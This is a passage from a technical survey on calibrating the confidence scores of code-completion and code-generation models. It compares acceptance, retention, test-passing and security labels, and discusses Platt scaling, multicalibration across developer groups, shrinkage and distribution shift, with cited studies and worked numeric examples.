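| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% | 0.02 |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% | 0.00 |

More than half of the accepted suggestions had changed within ten minutes, but most of the changes were small. Only about 12% of the displayed suggestions were still in the code unchanged after ten minutes. The base rate for retention can therefore be 12% or 20%, depending on whether suggestions with small edits count as retained.

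Acceptance rate correlated with perceived productivity at 0.24, the highest of all the measures. Ziegler and colleagues had expected retention to do better. They suggest that a template the user can edit may help more than an obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. However, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variation in perceived productivity between users, and users who feel more productive may not finish sooner. Because the correlation is between users, those who accept more may feel more productive even if acceptance is a poor guide to which of their suggestions were useful.

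Acceptance also varied with the time of day and week. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, about 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. Once Ziegler and colleagues accounted for who was working, the time itself had little effect, but people coding outside their usual times accepted a smaller share of suggestions.

Retention figures differ across tools. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) analysed telemetry from a completion service for Ansible, a language for configuring computers, and found that users deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted and changed at least half of the text in another 7%. One proposed explanation is again that grey text is hard to review.

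Retention becomes harder to interpret over longer periods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) studied code by AI agents, which write whole changes rather than completions. The same agent's code can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how one tracks and weights the lines. In one project, developers later modified 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the 73% comes from only 30 lines.

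Outcomes can also conflict after code enters a product. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated code has a build failure rate about 1.3 times that of human code but is reverted less often. A forecaster would rate AI-generated code as riskier than human code if trained on build failures, but safer if trained on reverts.

### Why token probabilities may track none of these labels

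A model has to divide its probability among all the good continuations of the same code. Suppose it gives a 96% chance that the next line returns the average, split equally over four correct ways of writing that line. Each version gets only 24%, although the model puts almost all its probability on lines that do the same thing.

The geometric mean can also give a higher score to a longer way of writing the same thing. If the choice between the four versions depends on a single token with probability 0.24, and every later token has probability 0.99, a version with one later token has a confidence of 0.49, while a version with nine has 0.86.

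Boilerplate gets the highest confidence scores because it is so predictable. Once a Python file contains `if __name__`, the rest of the standard line is almost certain, so the suggestion scores close to 1 whether or not the developer wants to keep it. A mistake or an insecure habit can also score high if it appears often enough in the training data.

Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured how predictable code is in 14 languages. Their measure, perplexity, is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a confidence of 0.57 is a perplexity of about 1.8. They applied 18 models, including some from 2026 in the latest revision, to 2,254 files (161 per language) from 881 GitHub projects.

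Shell scripts had the highest perplexity in all 18 models. Java was always among the three lowest, and Go, C# and PHP were also low on average. The numbers changed from model to model, but the general order of the languages did not, and the median correlation between two models' language profiles was 0.95. A language's share of the training data for LLaMA, one of the model families, did not clearly explain the differences. Kotti and colleagues think that static types may narrow the set of legal continuations, while scripting languages leave many next lines plausible. They did not test this explanation directly, and 14 languages is a small sample for a statistical comparison.

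They suggest that teams could review generated code more strictly in high-perplexity languages such as Shell, but the study lacks the evidence to support this. It measured perplexity on existing files, mostly written before code-generation tools were common, and no developers accepted or rejected suggestions. Acceptance may even follow the opposite pattern in the Copilot data. Ziegler and colleagues found higher acceptance in Python and JavaScript than in TypeScript, which adds static types to JavaScript. They suspect that typed languages already had good conventional completion, which left less for Copilot to add.

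### One set of scores, two labels

Take 1,000 invented suggestions with three confidence levels, and record both whether the developer accepts each one and whether it passes its tests:

| Confidence | Suggestions | Accepted | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 15% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 37% | 80% |

A map that turns the three confidences into 15%, 26% and 37% is perfectly calibrated for acceptance. Here is the same map scored against the tests, and then a map fitted to the tests:

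| Map | Outcome | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to acceptance | Acceptance | 0 | 0.04 |
| Fitted to acceptance | Passing tests | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Fitted to tests | Passing tests | 0 | 0.10 |

The map fitted to acceptance greatly underestimates the probability that code passes tests. Refitting it to test results corrects the calibration, and the same scores can then predict those results with more than twice the skill they reach for acceptance.

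The size of the error follows from how often the labels disagree. Among suggestions to which an acceptance map gives probability p,

(share that pass) − p = (share correct but dismissed) − (share wrong but accepted).

Suppose that in the top group, 47% of suggestions pass the tests but are dismissed, while 4% fail but are accepted. The 43-point difference equals the gap between the 80% pass rate and the 37% acceptance rate. One map can be calibrated for both labels only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally common at every predicted probability. Since developers dismiss about three quarters of the suggestions they see, most dismissed code would have to be wrong for the two to be equal.

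Retention has a simpler relationship with acceptance, because developers can only keep what they have accepted:

P(retained | score) = P(accepted | score) × P(retained | accepted, score).

If 46% of accepted suggestions survived unchanged at every confidence level, multiplying the acceptance forecasts by 0.46 would give retention forecasts of 7%, 12% and 17%. But developers may rewrite low-confidence suggestions more often, in which case a constant factor would be wrong and retention would need its own recalibration map.

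### Committed code and logged completions

Engineers at Facebook had to choose between labels before large language models reached code editors. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) describes how Aye and colleagues trained completion models for Hack, a dialect of PHP, on three kinds of data: nearly a million finished source files, completions that developers had accepted, and edits logged whenever someone saved a file. They then tested a model on real users. The finished files contain the code that survived, including code nobody wanted help with, whereas the logged completions record what developers picked when they used the tool.

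*Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021), also from Facebook, warns that synthetic examples differ from real completions and recommends training on real selections to reduce the difference. The difference can be large. Ziegler and colleagues cite an evaluation of IntelliCode, a Microsoft tool that proposes method calls, in which the top five suggestions included the correct call 90% of the time offline but only 70% in actual use. The JetBrains maps were subject to the same kind of difference because they were fitted on masked files and applied to logs.

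### Calibration for code summaries

A code summary is a short description of what a function does. It has no tests to pass, so its label has to come from human judgement. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (2024, presented at FSE 2025), Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed count a summary as good if it is similar enough to the one a person wrote. They chose the cut-offs on automatic similarity measures that best reproduced human ratings for 210 Java methods. For each method, three people had rated how similar a generated summary was to the original.

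They then generated summaries for 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions with GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-70b and DeepSeek-Coder-33b. With a balanced cut-off, between 13% and 26% of the summaries succeeded. Raw confidence had an ECE between 0.31 and 0.68 and a skill between −0.40 and −3.94. Platt-scaled confidence, tested on repositories not used for fitting, had an ECE of at most 0.03 and a skill between 0.03 and 0.11.

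They also tried a strict cut-off, which few wrongly approved summaries pass, and a lenient one, which few good summaries fail. The Java summaries and their token probabilities stayed the same, and each label got its own Platt map:

| Model | Success rate, strict | Skill, strict | Success rate, lenient | Skill, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70b | 6% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 4% | 0.35 | 22% | 0.12 |
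| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.08 |

For two of the models, skill roughly tripled under the strict label. Virk and colleagues attribute this partly to the low success rates, but GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate and almost no skill, so low success rates alone can't explain the increase. The strict label requires nearly the same wording as the human summary, and token probabilities are probably best at predicting wording. Spiess and colleagues found the same contrast between exact matches and tests.

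In one example, a poor and a good summary had raw confidences of 0.82 and 0.81, which the improved method changed to 0.42 and 0.87. No Platt map with a plausible slope could separate two scores that close, so the gain presumably came from using a different score. Because later tokens in a summary are nearly always very probable, Virk and colleagues also computed confidence from only the first few. For GPT-3.5 on Java, each of the first seven tokens added information about quality, and including more reduced the skill. Using only the first few tokens made little difference for CodeLlama's short Python summaries.

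### Calibration for security

Security is the strictest of the five labels. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to write Python programs for 100 tasks that invite a known type of vulnerability. Each model made 20 attempts per task at each of six randomness settings, for a total of 36,000 programs. A program counted as secure only if it passed all its functional tests and resisted the attack written for that task, and between 5% and 17% of programs met this standard.

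Token probabilities, available for two of the models, had an ECE of about 0.80. Average confidence was around 95%, but roughly one program in seven was secure. For GPT-4o-mini at the lowest setting, the Brier score of 0.78 implies a Brier skill score of about −5.3. Platt scaling would remove nearly all of that overconfidence. However, the published figures are compatible with a confidence score that carries no information about security, in which case scaling would cause bucket collapse.

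Asking the models to state a probability worked better, with an ECE of 0.25 for Gemini and above 0.40 for the other two. A third method had an ECE of almost zero, but only because it calculated confidence from the results of the security check. Its confidence in each program was the share of that task's 20 programs that had passed, so it can't help with a program that nobody has tested.

The models' stated confidence was better calibrated for security than for function. Gemini's ECE was about 0.16 for security and 0.43 for passing functional tests. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models estimate security more reliably, but the models may simply state lower probabilities when the question mentions security. That would produce the same result even if they couldn't tell secure programs from insecure ones. Every secure program also passes its functional tests, so the pass rate for function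 can't be lower than the rate for security, and the larger overconfidence about function must come from higher stated probabilities.

In a second experiment, the models attempted 125 repairs of known vulnerabilities in real projects, across four programming languages. The ECE of their stated confidence rose from 0.16–0.41 to 0.70–0.73. The label was defined the same way, but the tasks were harder and the models' confidence did not fall to match.

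### Acceptance as a practical target

Acceptance is by far the easiest of these labels to collect. JetBrains' logs supplied nearly 25 million examples in six months, while the study of summaries had 10,000 functions and the study of security had 100 tasks. Acceptance requires no one to write tests or attacks, can be recorded for unfinished code that no test suite could run, and is available within seconds. Retention requires the editor to track a piece of text through later edits, and Ziegler and colleagues thank two engineers for building the "highly complex" telemetry needed to do this.

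Acceptance is also close to the decision a completion tool makes. If the editor has to choose whether to interrupt someone, it makes sense to estimate the chance that they will take the suggestion, and a correct suggestion at the wrong moment is a failure. JetBrains tracks acceptance and explicit cancellations together as a product measure, and has reported improving both without retraining the model that writes the code. The acceptance rate can therefore change while the quality of the model's code stays the same.

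Ziegler and colleagues' results favour acceptance, but they warn against making it the only criterion. A tool could split each suggestion in half and offer the halves separately, which would turn one acceptance into two without helping anyone. A developer with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of suggestions and get nothing from them. A map fitted to acceptance would reflect these distortions, and its probabilities would still be perfectly calibrated to acceptance.

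The choice of target matters most when the editor displays the forecast. A developer who sees "26%" next to a suggestion could easily read it as the chance that the code is correct. In the invented example above, suggestions with that forecast pass their tests 60% of the time.

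## One map for many developers, projects and languages

Platt scaling fits a single map from confidence to acceptance probability, using suggestions pooled from all developers. If developers accept suggestions at different rates for the same confidence, a forecast of 26% can match the average acceptance rate and still be wrong for every developer who sees it.

### Calibrated overall and wrong for everyone

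Suppose cautious and eager developers receive equally many suggestions, half of them at low confidence and half at high:

| Developers | Accepted at low confidence | Accepted at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 30% |
| Eager | 50% | 70% |
| Together | 30% | 50% |

A global map that predicts 30% acceptance at low confidence and 50% at high confidence has an ECE of zero, yet every prediction is 20 percentage points too high for the cautious developers and 20 points too low for the eager ones. More data or a better curve won't fix these errors, because they are grouping loss. Both points fall exactly on the diagonal in a reliability diagram of all suggestions, so the problem is visible only in separate diagrams for each group.

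| Forecast | Resolution | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Global map of confidence | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Each group's average acceptance rate | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Separate map of confidence for each group | 0.050 | 0.21 |

In this example, knowing the group improves the predictions four times as much as knowing the confidence. A shared slope with a separate intercept for each group is enough, so two complete maps aren't necessary. The best such fit predicts 12% and 28% for the cautious developers and 48% and 72% for the eager ones, within about two points of the true rates.

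### A slope that points the wrong way

The damage can be worse if the groups also differ in how confident the model is. Let group A write mostly routine code, which the model finds easy to predict but which these developers would rather type themselves. Group B works with an unfamiliar library and accepts a lot of help. Both groups receive the same number of suggestions:

| Developers | Accepted at low confidence | Accepted at high confidence | Share of suggestions at high confidence |
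|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Group B | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Together | 46% | 24% | 50% |

Group B receives 90% of the low-confidence suggestions, so the pooled acceptance rate at low confidence is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%. Group A receives 90% of the high-confidence suggestions, so the pooled rate at high confidence is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. Platt scaling therefore fits a negative slope, although acceptance rises with confidence in both groups. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The map predicts 24% acceptance for group B's high-confidence suggestions, where the true rate is 60%, and 46% for group A's low-confidence suggestions, where the true rate is 10%.

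The usual measures don't reveal the problem. The ECE is zero and the skill is a respectable 0.05, but all of that skill comes from the correlation between confidence and who the developer is. Fitting a separate map for each developer would raise the skill to 0.12 and rank each developer's suggestions correctly.

The pooled slope is the sum of two effects. Going from low to high confidence raises acceptance by 10 points within each group. It also cuts group B's share of the suggestions from 90% to 10%, and group B's acceptance rate is 40 points higher, so pooled acceptance changes by 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −22 points. With a milder imbalance, the effects can cancel. If 62.5% of group A's suggestions and 37.5% of group B's had high confidence, developers would accept 35% at both levels. Confidence would then look like a weak signal unless someone split the logs by group.

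Mixing developers in one map probably explains only a small part of the near-zero skill in the JetBrains logs. Fitting a separate map to each developer should reveal any signal that mixing had hidden, but the skill of those maps averaged just 0.020. However, some of them may have had too little history to learn the right slope.

### Which groups matter

The importance of a grouping depends on how much of the variation in outcomes it accounts for. That proportion is the groups' resolution divided by the uncertainty,

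Σ w(f − r)² / (r(1 − r)),

which is also the skill of a forecaster who knows only the group. The estimates below use figures from Koohestani and colleagues but are not in their study.

Acceptance rates for the three languages range only from 23.4% to 28.1%. Resolution by language is 0.0004 and uncertainty is 0.192, so language explains about 0.2% of the variation in acceptance. A separate intercept for each language can raise skill by only about 0.002. Separate slopes could add more if the relationship between confidence and acceptance differed by language, but there was little sign of this in the language-specific maps.

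Developers seem to differ far more. Koohestani and colleagues don't publish individual acceptance rates, but their per-person scores suggest a wide spread. Predicting acceptance from a running estimate of each developer's own rate gave an average Brier score of about 0.169, compared with 0.192 for always predicting 26% on the whole log. Differences between developers would produce this drop, because the average of r(1 − r), where r is a developer's acceptance rate, falls as the rates spread out.

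The Brier score also varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.054. If everyone accepted 26% of suggestions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.037 for people with 33 suggestions and 0.021 for people with 100. If chance explained the spread, it would be smaller among more active people, but it was 0.053 in the low-activity group and 0.055 in the high-activity group. Most of the spread must reflect real differences between people.

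An average acceptance rate of 23% or 24% per developer, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, would roughly reproduce both figures. Knowing the developer would then explain about 5% of the variation in outcomes, about 25 times as much as knowing the language. The estimate is rough because the scores are averaged over people, not records, so someone with 30 suggestions counts as much as someone with 3,000. If heavy users resemble each other, the developer's identity explains a smaller share of the variation in the 24 million outcomes. A table of acceptance rates by developer would resolve this uncertainty.

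### Multicalibration

Separate maps are simple if every suggestion belongs to exactly one group, but in an editor the groups overlap. One suggestion can be in Python, in a notebook, at the start of a line and for a new user. Fitting a map for every combination would soon leave too little data for each map.

Multicalibration requires calibration within each listed group, but not within every combination of groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent a kind of discrimination. A lender's model could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which may be right on average but is unfair to the members who would certainly repay. If the data can identify those members, a multicalibrated model must also be right on average for them.

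Formally, a forecaster is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every listed group g and every predicted probability v,

|E[Y | prediction = v, case in g] − v| ≤ α.

The full definition exempts a fraction α of each group to allow for predictions that very few cases share. The global map for cautious and eager developers doesn't meet this definition for any α below 0.20.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing forecaster:

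1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals.
2. For each group and each interval, collect the group's cases whose current prediction lies in that interval. Skip the collection if it is very small.
3. Compare the collection's average prediction with its observed frequency.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in the collection, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
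5. Keep going through the groups, because correcting one can upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when no collection needs correcting.
6. Replace the predictions in each interval with their average.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the software has to store the corrections and apply them to new cases in the same order.

The algorithm must stop because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. Shifting a share w of the cases by their average error d lowers the score by w·d². For the cautious and eager developers, four corrections of 20 percentage points, each to a quarter of the suggestions, lower it by 4 × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the grouping loss of the global map.

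This works only if the corrections happen to come in the right order. Suppose the algorithm first moves the eager developers' low-confidence suggestions from 30% to 50%. They now share an interval with the same developers' high-confidence suggestions, which are still at 50%, so the algorithm can no longer separate them and moves both to 60%. If the cautious developers' suggestions merge in the same way, every suggestion gets the average for its developer's group. The forecast is then perfectly multicalibrated but ignores confidence, and its skill is 0.17 instead of 0.21. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites this repeated rounding of predictions to a few values as one reason useful algorithms are hard to design.

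The amount of data required depends mostly on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound in which the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data. But halving the tolerance multiplies the required sample by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share of the cases multiplies it by 2.8. One developer among 760,000 is far too small a group, but developers who have accepted over 40% of their suggestions could be a large enough one.

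### How often group corrections help

Ordinary recalibration already removes whatever error the groups have in common. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much remains. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, and recorded the calibration error of the worst group. These are four of their results, using a smoothed version of ECE:

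| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression on everyone | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, health survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, health survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The naive Bayes classifier was badly calibrated for every group, and isotonic regression removed most of the worst group's error without using group labels. Raw code-model confidence is similar because it was far too high in all three languages. The neural network was already nearly calibrated, and the group corrections made its calibration worse. On tabular data, Hansen and colleagues found no significant benefit from group corrections for such networks. On images and text, the same algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five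 of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02.

The algorithms overfit easily and need careful tuning. They also need data that the model was not trained on. Setting that data aside can make the model less accurate, though a code assistant's logs provide it without shrinking the training set. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) is slightly more favourable, finding that some models start with low error in every group but that further correction generally helps.

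Platt scaling can also make multicalibration worse. In one test in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), on US Census survey data about laptop computers, Platt scaling raised a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.406, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. A measure of overall calibration error rose almost as much under Platt scaling, from 0.035 to 0.383, so the harm probably came mostly from fitting the wrong curve rather than from differences between groups.

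### Groups that reveal hidden errors

A team that wants to correct a forecast still has to choose the groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that the obvious choice can miss large errors. They predicted whether answers by Qwen3-8B, an open language model, were correct. Some of their groups were based on topics, such as medicine or computer security, and others on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A second model labelled each chain of thought by answering questions such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step.

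After correction for topic alone, computer security answers with a predicted 70% to 80% chance of being right looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the chain of thought included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Average confidence was almost the same in both sets, so overconfidence in the first had cancelled out underconfidence in the second. The percentages imply only 87 answers in total, but the same kind of error appeared in other topics and on all four sets of questions.

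The Brier scores on fresh questions were:

| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one map for all) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Chain of thought | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the chain-of-thought groups to the topics reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. These groups alone beat the topics alone on three of the four sets, all except PopQA.

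Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can improve the result only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't. The extra groups might cover cases that belonged to no group, or split a group in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Even then, the result may not improve, because the algorithm always makes the largest available correction, which can lead to a worse result later.

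Grouping code suggestions by programming language may leave most of the error in place, as grouping these answers by topic did. A completion model such as Mellum writes no chain of thought, so more informative groupings would have to use data from the editor. Typing speed and the time since the last suggestion are candidates because they may indicate whether the developer is following a plan or looking for ideas.

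### Separate Platt maps for similar code

An algorithm can also find the groups. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, fitted a separate Platt map to each cluster of similar programming problems, which they call local Platt scaling. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks:

| Task | Cases for fitting | Cases for testing | What counts as success |
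|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs | 1,917 | 777 | Exact match, or edit progress |
| Repairing security vulnerabilities | 1,615 | 1,041 | Edit progress, or passing static checks |
| Revising code after a reviewer's comment | 1,917 | 900 | Exact match, or edit progress |

Edit progress means the model's revision is closer to the correct code than the original was. Static checks look for known faults without running the program.

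Spiess and colleagues had found that Platt-scaled confidence had no skill in program repair. Lin and colleagues suspected that the confidence formula was the cause. A repair mostly copies existing code, so nearly all its tokens have probabilities close to 1, and averaging hides the few that matter. They tried using the lowest token probability in the whole revision instead. With one global map, this formula had the best or tied-best Brier score of the five they tested for all 14 models on bug repair. For five of the models, the scaled confidence from the arithmetic mean all fell into a single bin. The improvement came from a better confidence score and didn't involve groups.

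Local Platt scaling then works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each problem and its proposed revision into a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
2. A program compresses the list to 20 numbers and adds the confidence score.
3. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of cases and leaves the rest as outliers. The minimum cluster size is between 50 and 150 cases.
4. Each cluster gets its own slope and intercept.
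5. A new case uses the map of its nearest neighbour's cluster. Outliers get the global map or keep their raw confidence, whichever setting worked better.

For the lowest token probability, the results were as follows. The averages are calculated from the published figures for each model:

| Task and outcome | Average ECE, one map | Average ECE, cluster maps | Models with lower ECE | Models with lower Brier score |
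|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 0.052 | 0.034 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bugs, edit progress | 0.059 | 0.039 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.034 | 0.030 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vulnerabilities, static checks | 0.044 | 0.033 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Review comments, exact match | 0.154 | 0.115 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Review comments, edit progress | 0.185 | 0.104 | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

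For static checks, the averages leave out two models whose global map had collapsed, though Lin and colleagues count both as improved.

The cluster maps made a real difference only for review comments. DeepSeek-LLM 67B gained the most, with its ECE for edit progress falling from 0.24 to 0.08. But the ECE of DeepSeek-LLM 7B for exact matches rose from 0.06 to 0.10, and DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did not change on either outcome. One of the four Brier scores counted as improved for exact match also looks like a mistake, since the tables show Qwen2.5-Coder 32B getting slightly worse, from 0.18 with one map to 0.19 with cluster maps.

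The gains on bugs and vulnerabilities are too small to trust. With fewer than 800 test cases in eight or nine bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance. Lin and colleagues also searched 60 combinations of cluster settings for each model and outcome, and seem to have chosen the best one using the test data. Some improvement would then appear even if the clusters were meaningless. In a follow-up on two models and review comments, they found that 20% to 40% of the test cases were enough to choose settings that performed about as well.

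Better calibration did not always make the forecasts useful. Qwen2.5 72B made progress on 71% of the review comments. Its Brier score was 0.20 with one map and 0.17 with cluster maps, so its skill rose from 0.03 to 0.17. CodeLlama 70B made progress on 72%, and its Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.22 both imply negative skill, meaning that its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of 72%.

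Mixed groups may not fully explain the global Platt map's poor calibration on review comments, because the fitting and test cases also came from different collections. For exact matches by CodeLlama 70B, the global Platt map had an ECE of 0.21, the cluster maps had 0.10, and global temperature scaling, which has no intercept, had 0.09. Since a single global temperature did as well as the cluster maps, the global Platt map's main fault was probably an intercept that did not suit the test data. Temperature scaling didn't work for edit progress, where it left the ECE at 0.21.

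Lin and colleagues recommend one global map for most repair work and cluster maps for review comments. Their clusters would take a lot of computation in an editor, because the embedding model has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as Mellum, and has to run before every prediction. Clusters based on features the editor already records would take almost no extra computation.

### Click prediction in online advertising

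Advertising platforms have a similar problem. They predict the chance that someone clicks on an ad, and commonly rank ads by that chance multiplied by the price offered per click. Each prediction comes with fields of data, such as the advertiser, the website and the type of device. Field-aware calibration requires the average prediction to match the click rate for every value of a chosen field, such as each advertiser.

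Suppose two advertisers each offer $1 per click, with true click rates of 2% and 3%, and the platform predicts 2.5% for both. If their advertisements appear equally often, the predictions are calibrated overall. But the platform can't tell which advertisement is worth more, and it earns an average of 2.5 cents per display when it could earn 3. A field-aware map corrects this by adding a term for the advertiser to the global curve:

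ln(p/(1−p)) = a·s + b + c(advertiser).

A code assistant could use the same formula with the developer in place of the advertiser, but the correction would not change how suggestions rank. An advertising auction compares ads from different companies, so correcting one company's predictions can change the winner. An editor chooses among suggestions for one developer, so the formula adds the same term to all of them. This affects only the stated probabilities and any decision that compares those probabilities with a fixed threshold.

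### Too little data for each group

The main objection to finer groups is that their maps are noisier. An acceptance rate estimated from n suggestions has a standard error of about √(0.19/n), which is 10 percentage points for 20 suggestions and 1 point for 2,000. If developers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, a rate estimated from 20 of a developer's own suggestions is on average no more accurate than the global rate.

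Small samples affect slopes more than intercepts. Suppose the true slope on the log-odds of confidence is 0.5 for every developer, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and developers accept 26% of suggestions. With 20 suggestions per developer, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.5, so roughly one developer in six would get a negative slope by chance, which would rank their suggestions backwards. With 2,000 suggestions each, the standard error is 0.05 and negative slopes practically never occur.

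Shrinkage avoids the choice between a global estimate and a noisy personal one by averaging them, with more weight on the personal estimate as data accumulate:

estimate = n/(n + k) × own rate + k/(n + k) × global rate,

where k is the average variance of outcomes within developers divided by the variance of acceptance rates between developers. The more alike developers are, the larger k is and the longer the global rate dominates. With a spread of 10 points, k is about 0.18/0.01 = 18. Call it 20 for round numbers.

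Take two developers who have each accepted half of their suggestions, where the global rate is 26%. The one with 20 records gets equal weights and an estimate of 38%. The one with 2,000 records gets a weight of 99% on their own rate and an estimate of 49.8%. A developer who has dismissed all of their first 20 suggestions gets 13%, which is much more sensible than zero. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points, with k = 20) are:

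| Records | Global rate | Own rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Shrinkage helps most with short histories and does no harm with long ones. The average device in the JetBrains logs had 33 suggestions, which would give its own rate a weight of about 62%. For languages, k is about 470, but each language has millions of records, so they need no shrinkage.

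The same idea works for a whole Platt map. Write a developer's slope and intercept as the global values plus personal deviations, a + aᵤ and b + bᵤ, and minimise

log loss + aᵤ²/(2τₐ²) + bᵤ²/(2τ_b²).

The penalties keep both deviations near zero until there is enough data to outweigh the penalties. τₐ and τ_b are the standard deviations of slopes and intercepts between developers, which one can estimate from all developers' logs. If slopes barely differ, τₐ is very small, so each developer's slope stays close to the global slope while the intercept adapts.

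Koohestani and colleagues describe no such penalty for their personal maps. Shrinkage might have prevented the negative skill they found for person–project pairs with little data. It would also avoid having to decide when to give a new user a personal map.

### Adding features to confidence

Personal maps can do something that no map of confidence alone can: give different probabilities to two suggestions with the same confidence. The limit on skill from the ranking argument therefore no longer applies. With S for confidence and G for any further information,

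resolution with S and G = resolution with S + E[Var(P(accepted | S, G) | S)].

The last term is the part of the grouping loss that G explains. It can't be negative, so extra information never lowers the best possible skill, although a badly fitted model can still fail to benefit from it. For the cautious and eager developers, the formula gives 0.050 = 0.010 + 0.040.

A separate map for each of 760,000 devices isn't the only way to use this information. One logistic regression can take the developer's shrunken acceptance rate as an input, along with confidence:

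ln(p/(1−p)) = a·s + c·h + b,

where h is the log-odds of that rate. The model has three fitted numbers in total, however many developers there are, and it works from a new user's first suggestion, when h is simply the global value. The rate must come from earlier suggestions only, or the model will learn from the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

Most of the skill gained this way comes from telling developers apart. For the cautious and eager groups, skill rises from 0.04 to about 0.21, but the order of each developer's own suggestions stays the same. A forecast can therefore score much better on the pooled logs without helping the editor choose what to show any one developer. Comparing the forecast with each developer's running acceptance rate, the baseline for the personal maps, is the more relevant test.

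Beating it takes information that changes from one suggestion to the next, such as typing speed, which varies from minute to minute for the same person. Interactions may also matter. If high confidence is a good sign in the middle of a line but a sign of boilerplate at the start of a file, the model needs a different slope for each position. The personal maps used none of this information, so their low skill doesn't show how well a model with more inputs could predict acceptance.

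## When the data change after the map is fitted

Every recalibration map assumes that acceptance frequencies carry over from the fitting data to later suggestions. With S for the score, it needs

P(accepted | S = s) in use = P(accepted | S = s) in the fitting data

for every score s. Nothing else has to stay the same. Developers can receive many more high-confidence suggestions than before, and the overall acceptance rate can rise as a result, without making a single prediction wrong. But if they accepted 40% of suggestions with a confidence of 0.9 in January and accept only 25% in June, a map fitted in January is wrong in June, however well its curve matched the January data.

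### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under concept shift, the probability of acceptance changes for the same suggestion in the same situation, for example because developers become more selective. The map is then no longer calibrated, unless the changes cancel out at every score.

Under label shift, the base rate of acceptance changes, but scores keep the same distribution among accepted suggestions and the same distribution among dismissed ones. In the formula behind Platt's curve, the base-rate odds therefore change while the ratio of the two score densities stays fixed, so the old map's predictions between 0 and 1 become either all too high or all too low.

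Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes while each case keeps its probability. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, calls this "rather benign in principle", since a model that knows the probability of every case needs no change. A map of confidence knows only the score. Suppose two kinds of suggestion both have a confidence of 0.9:

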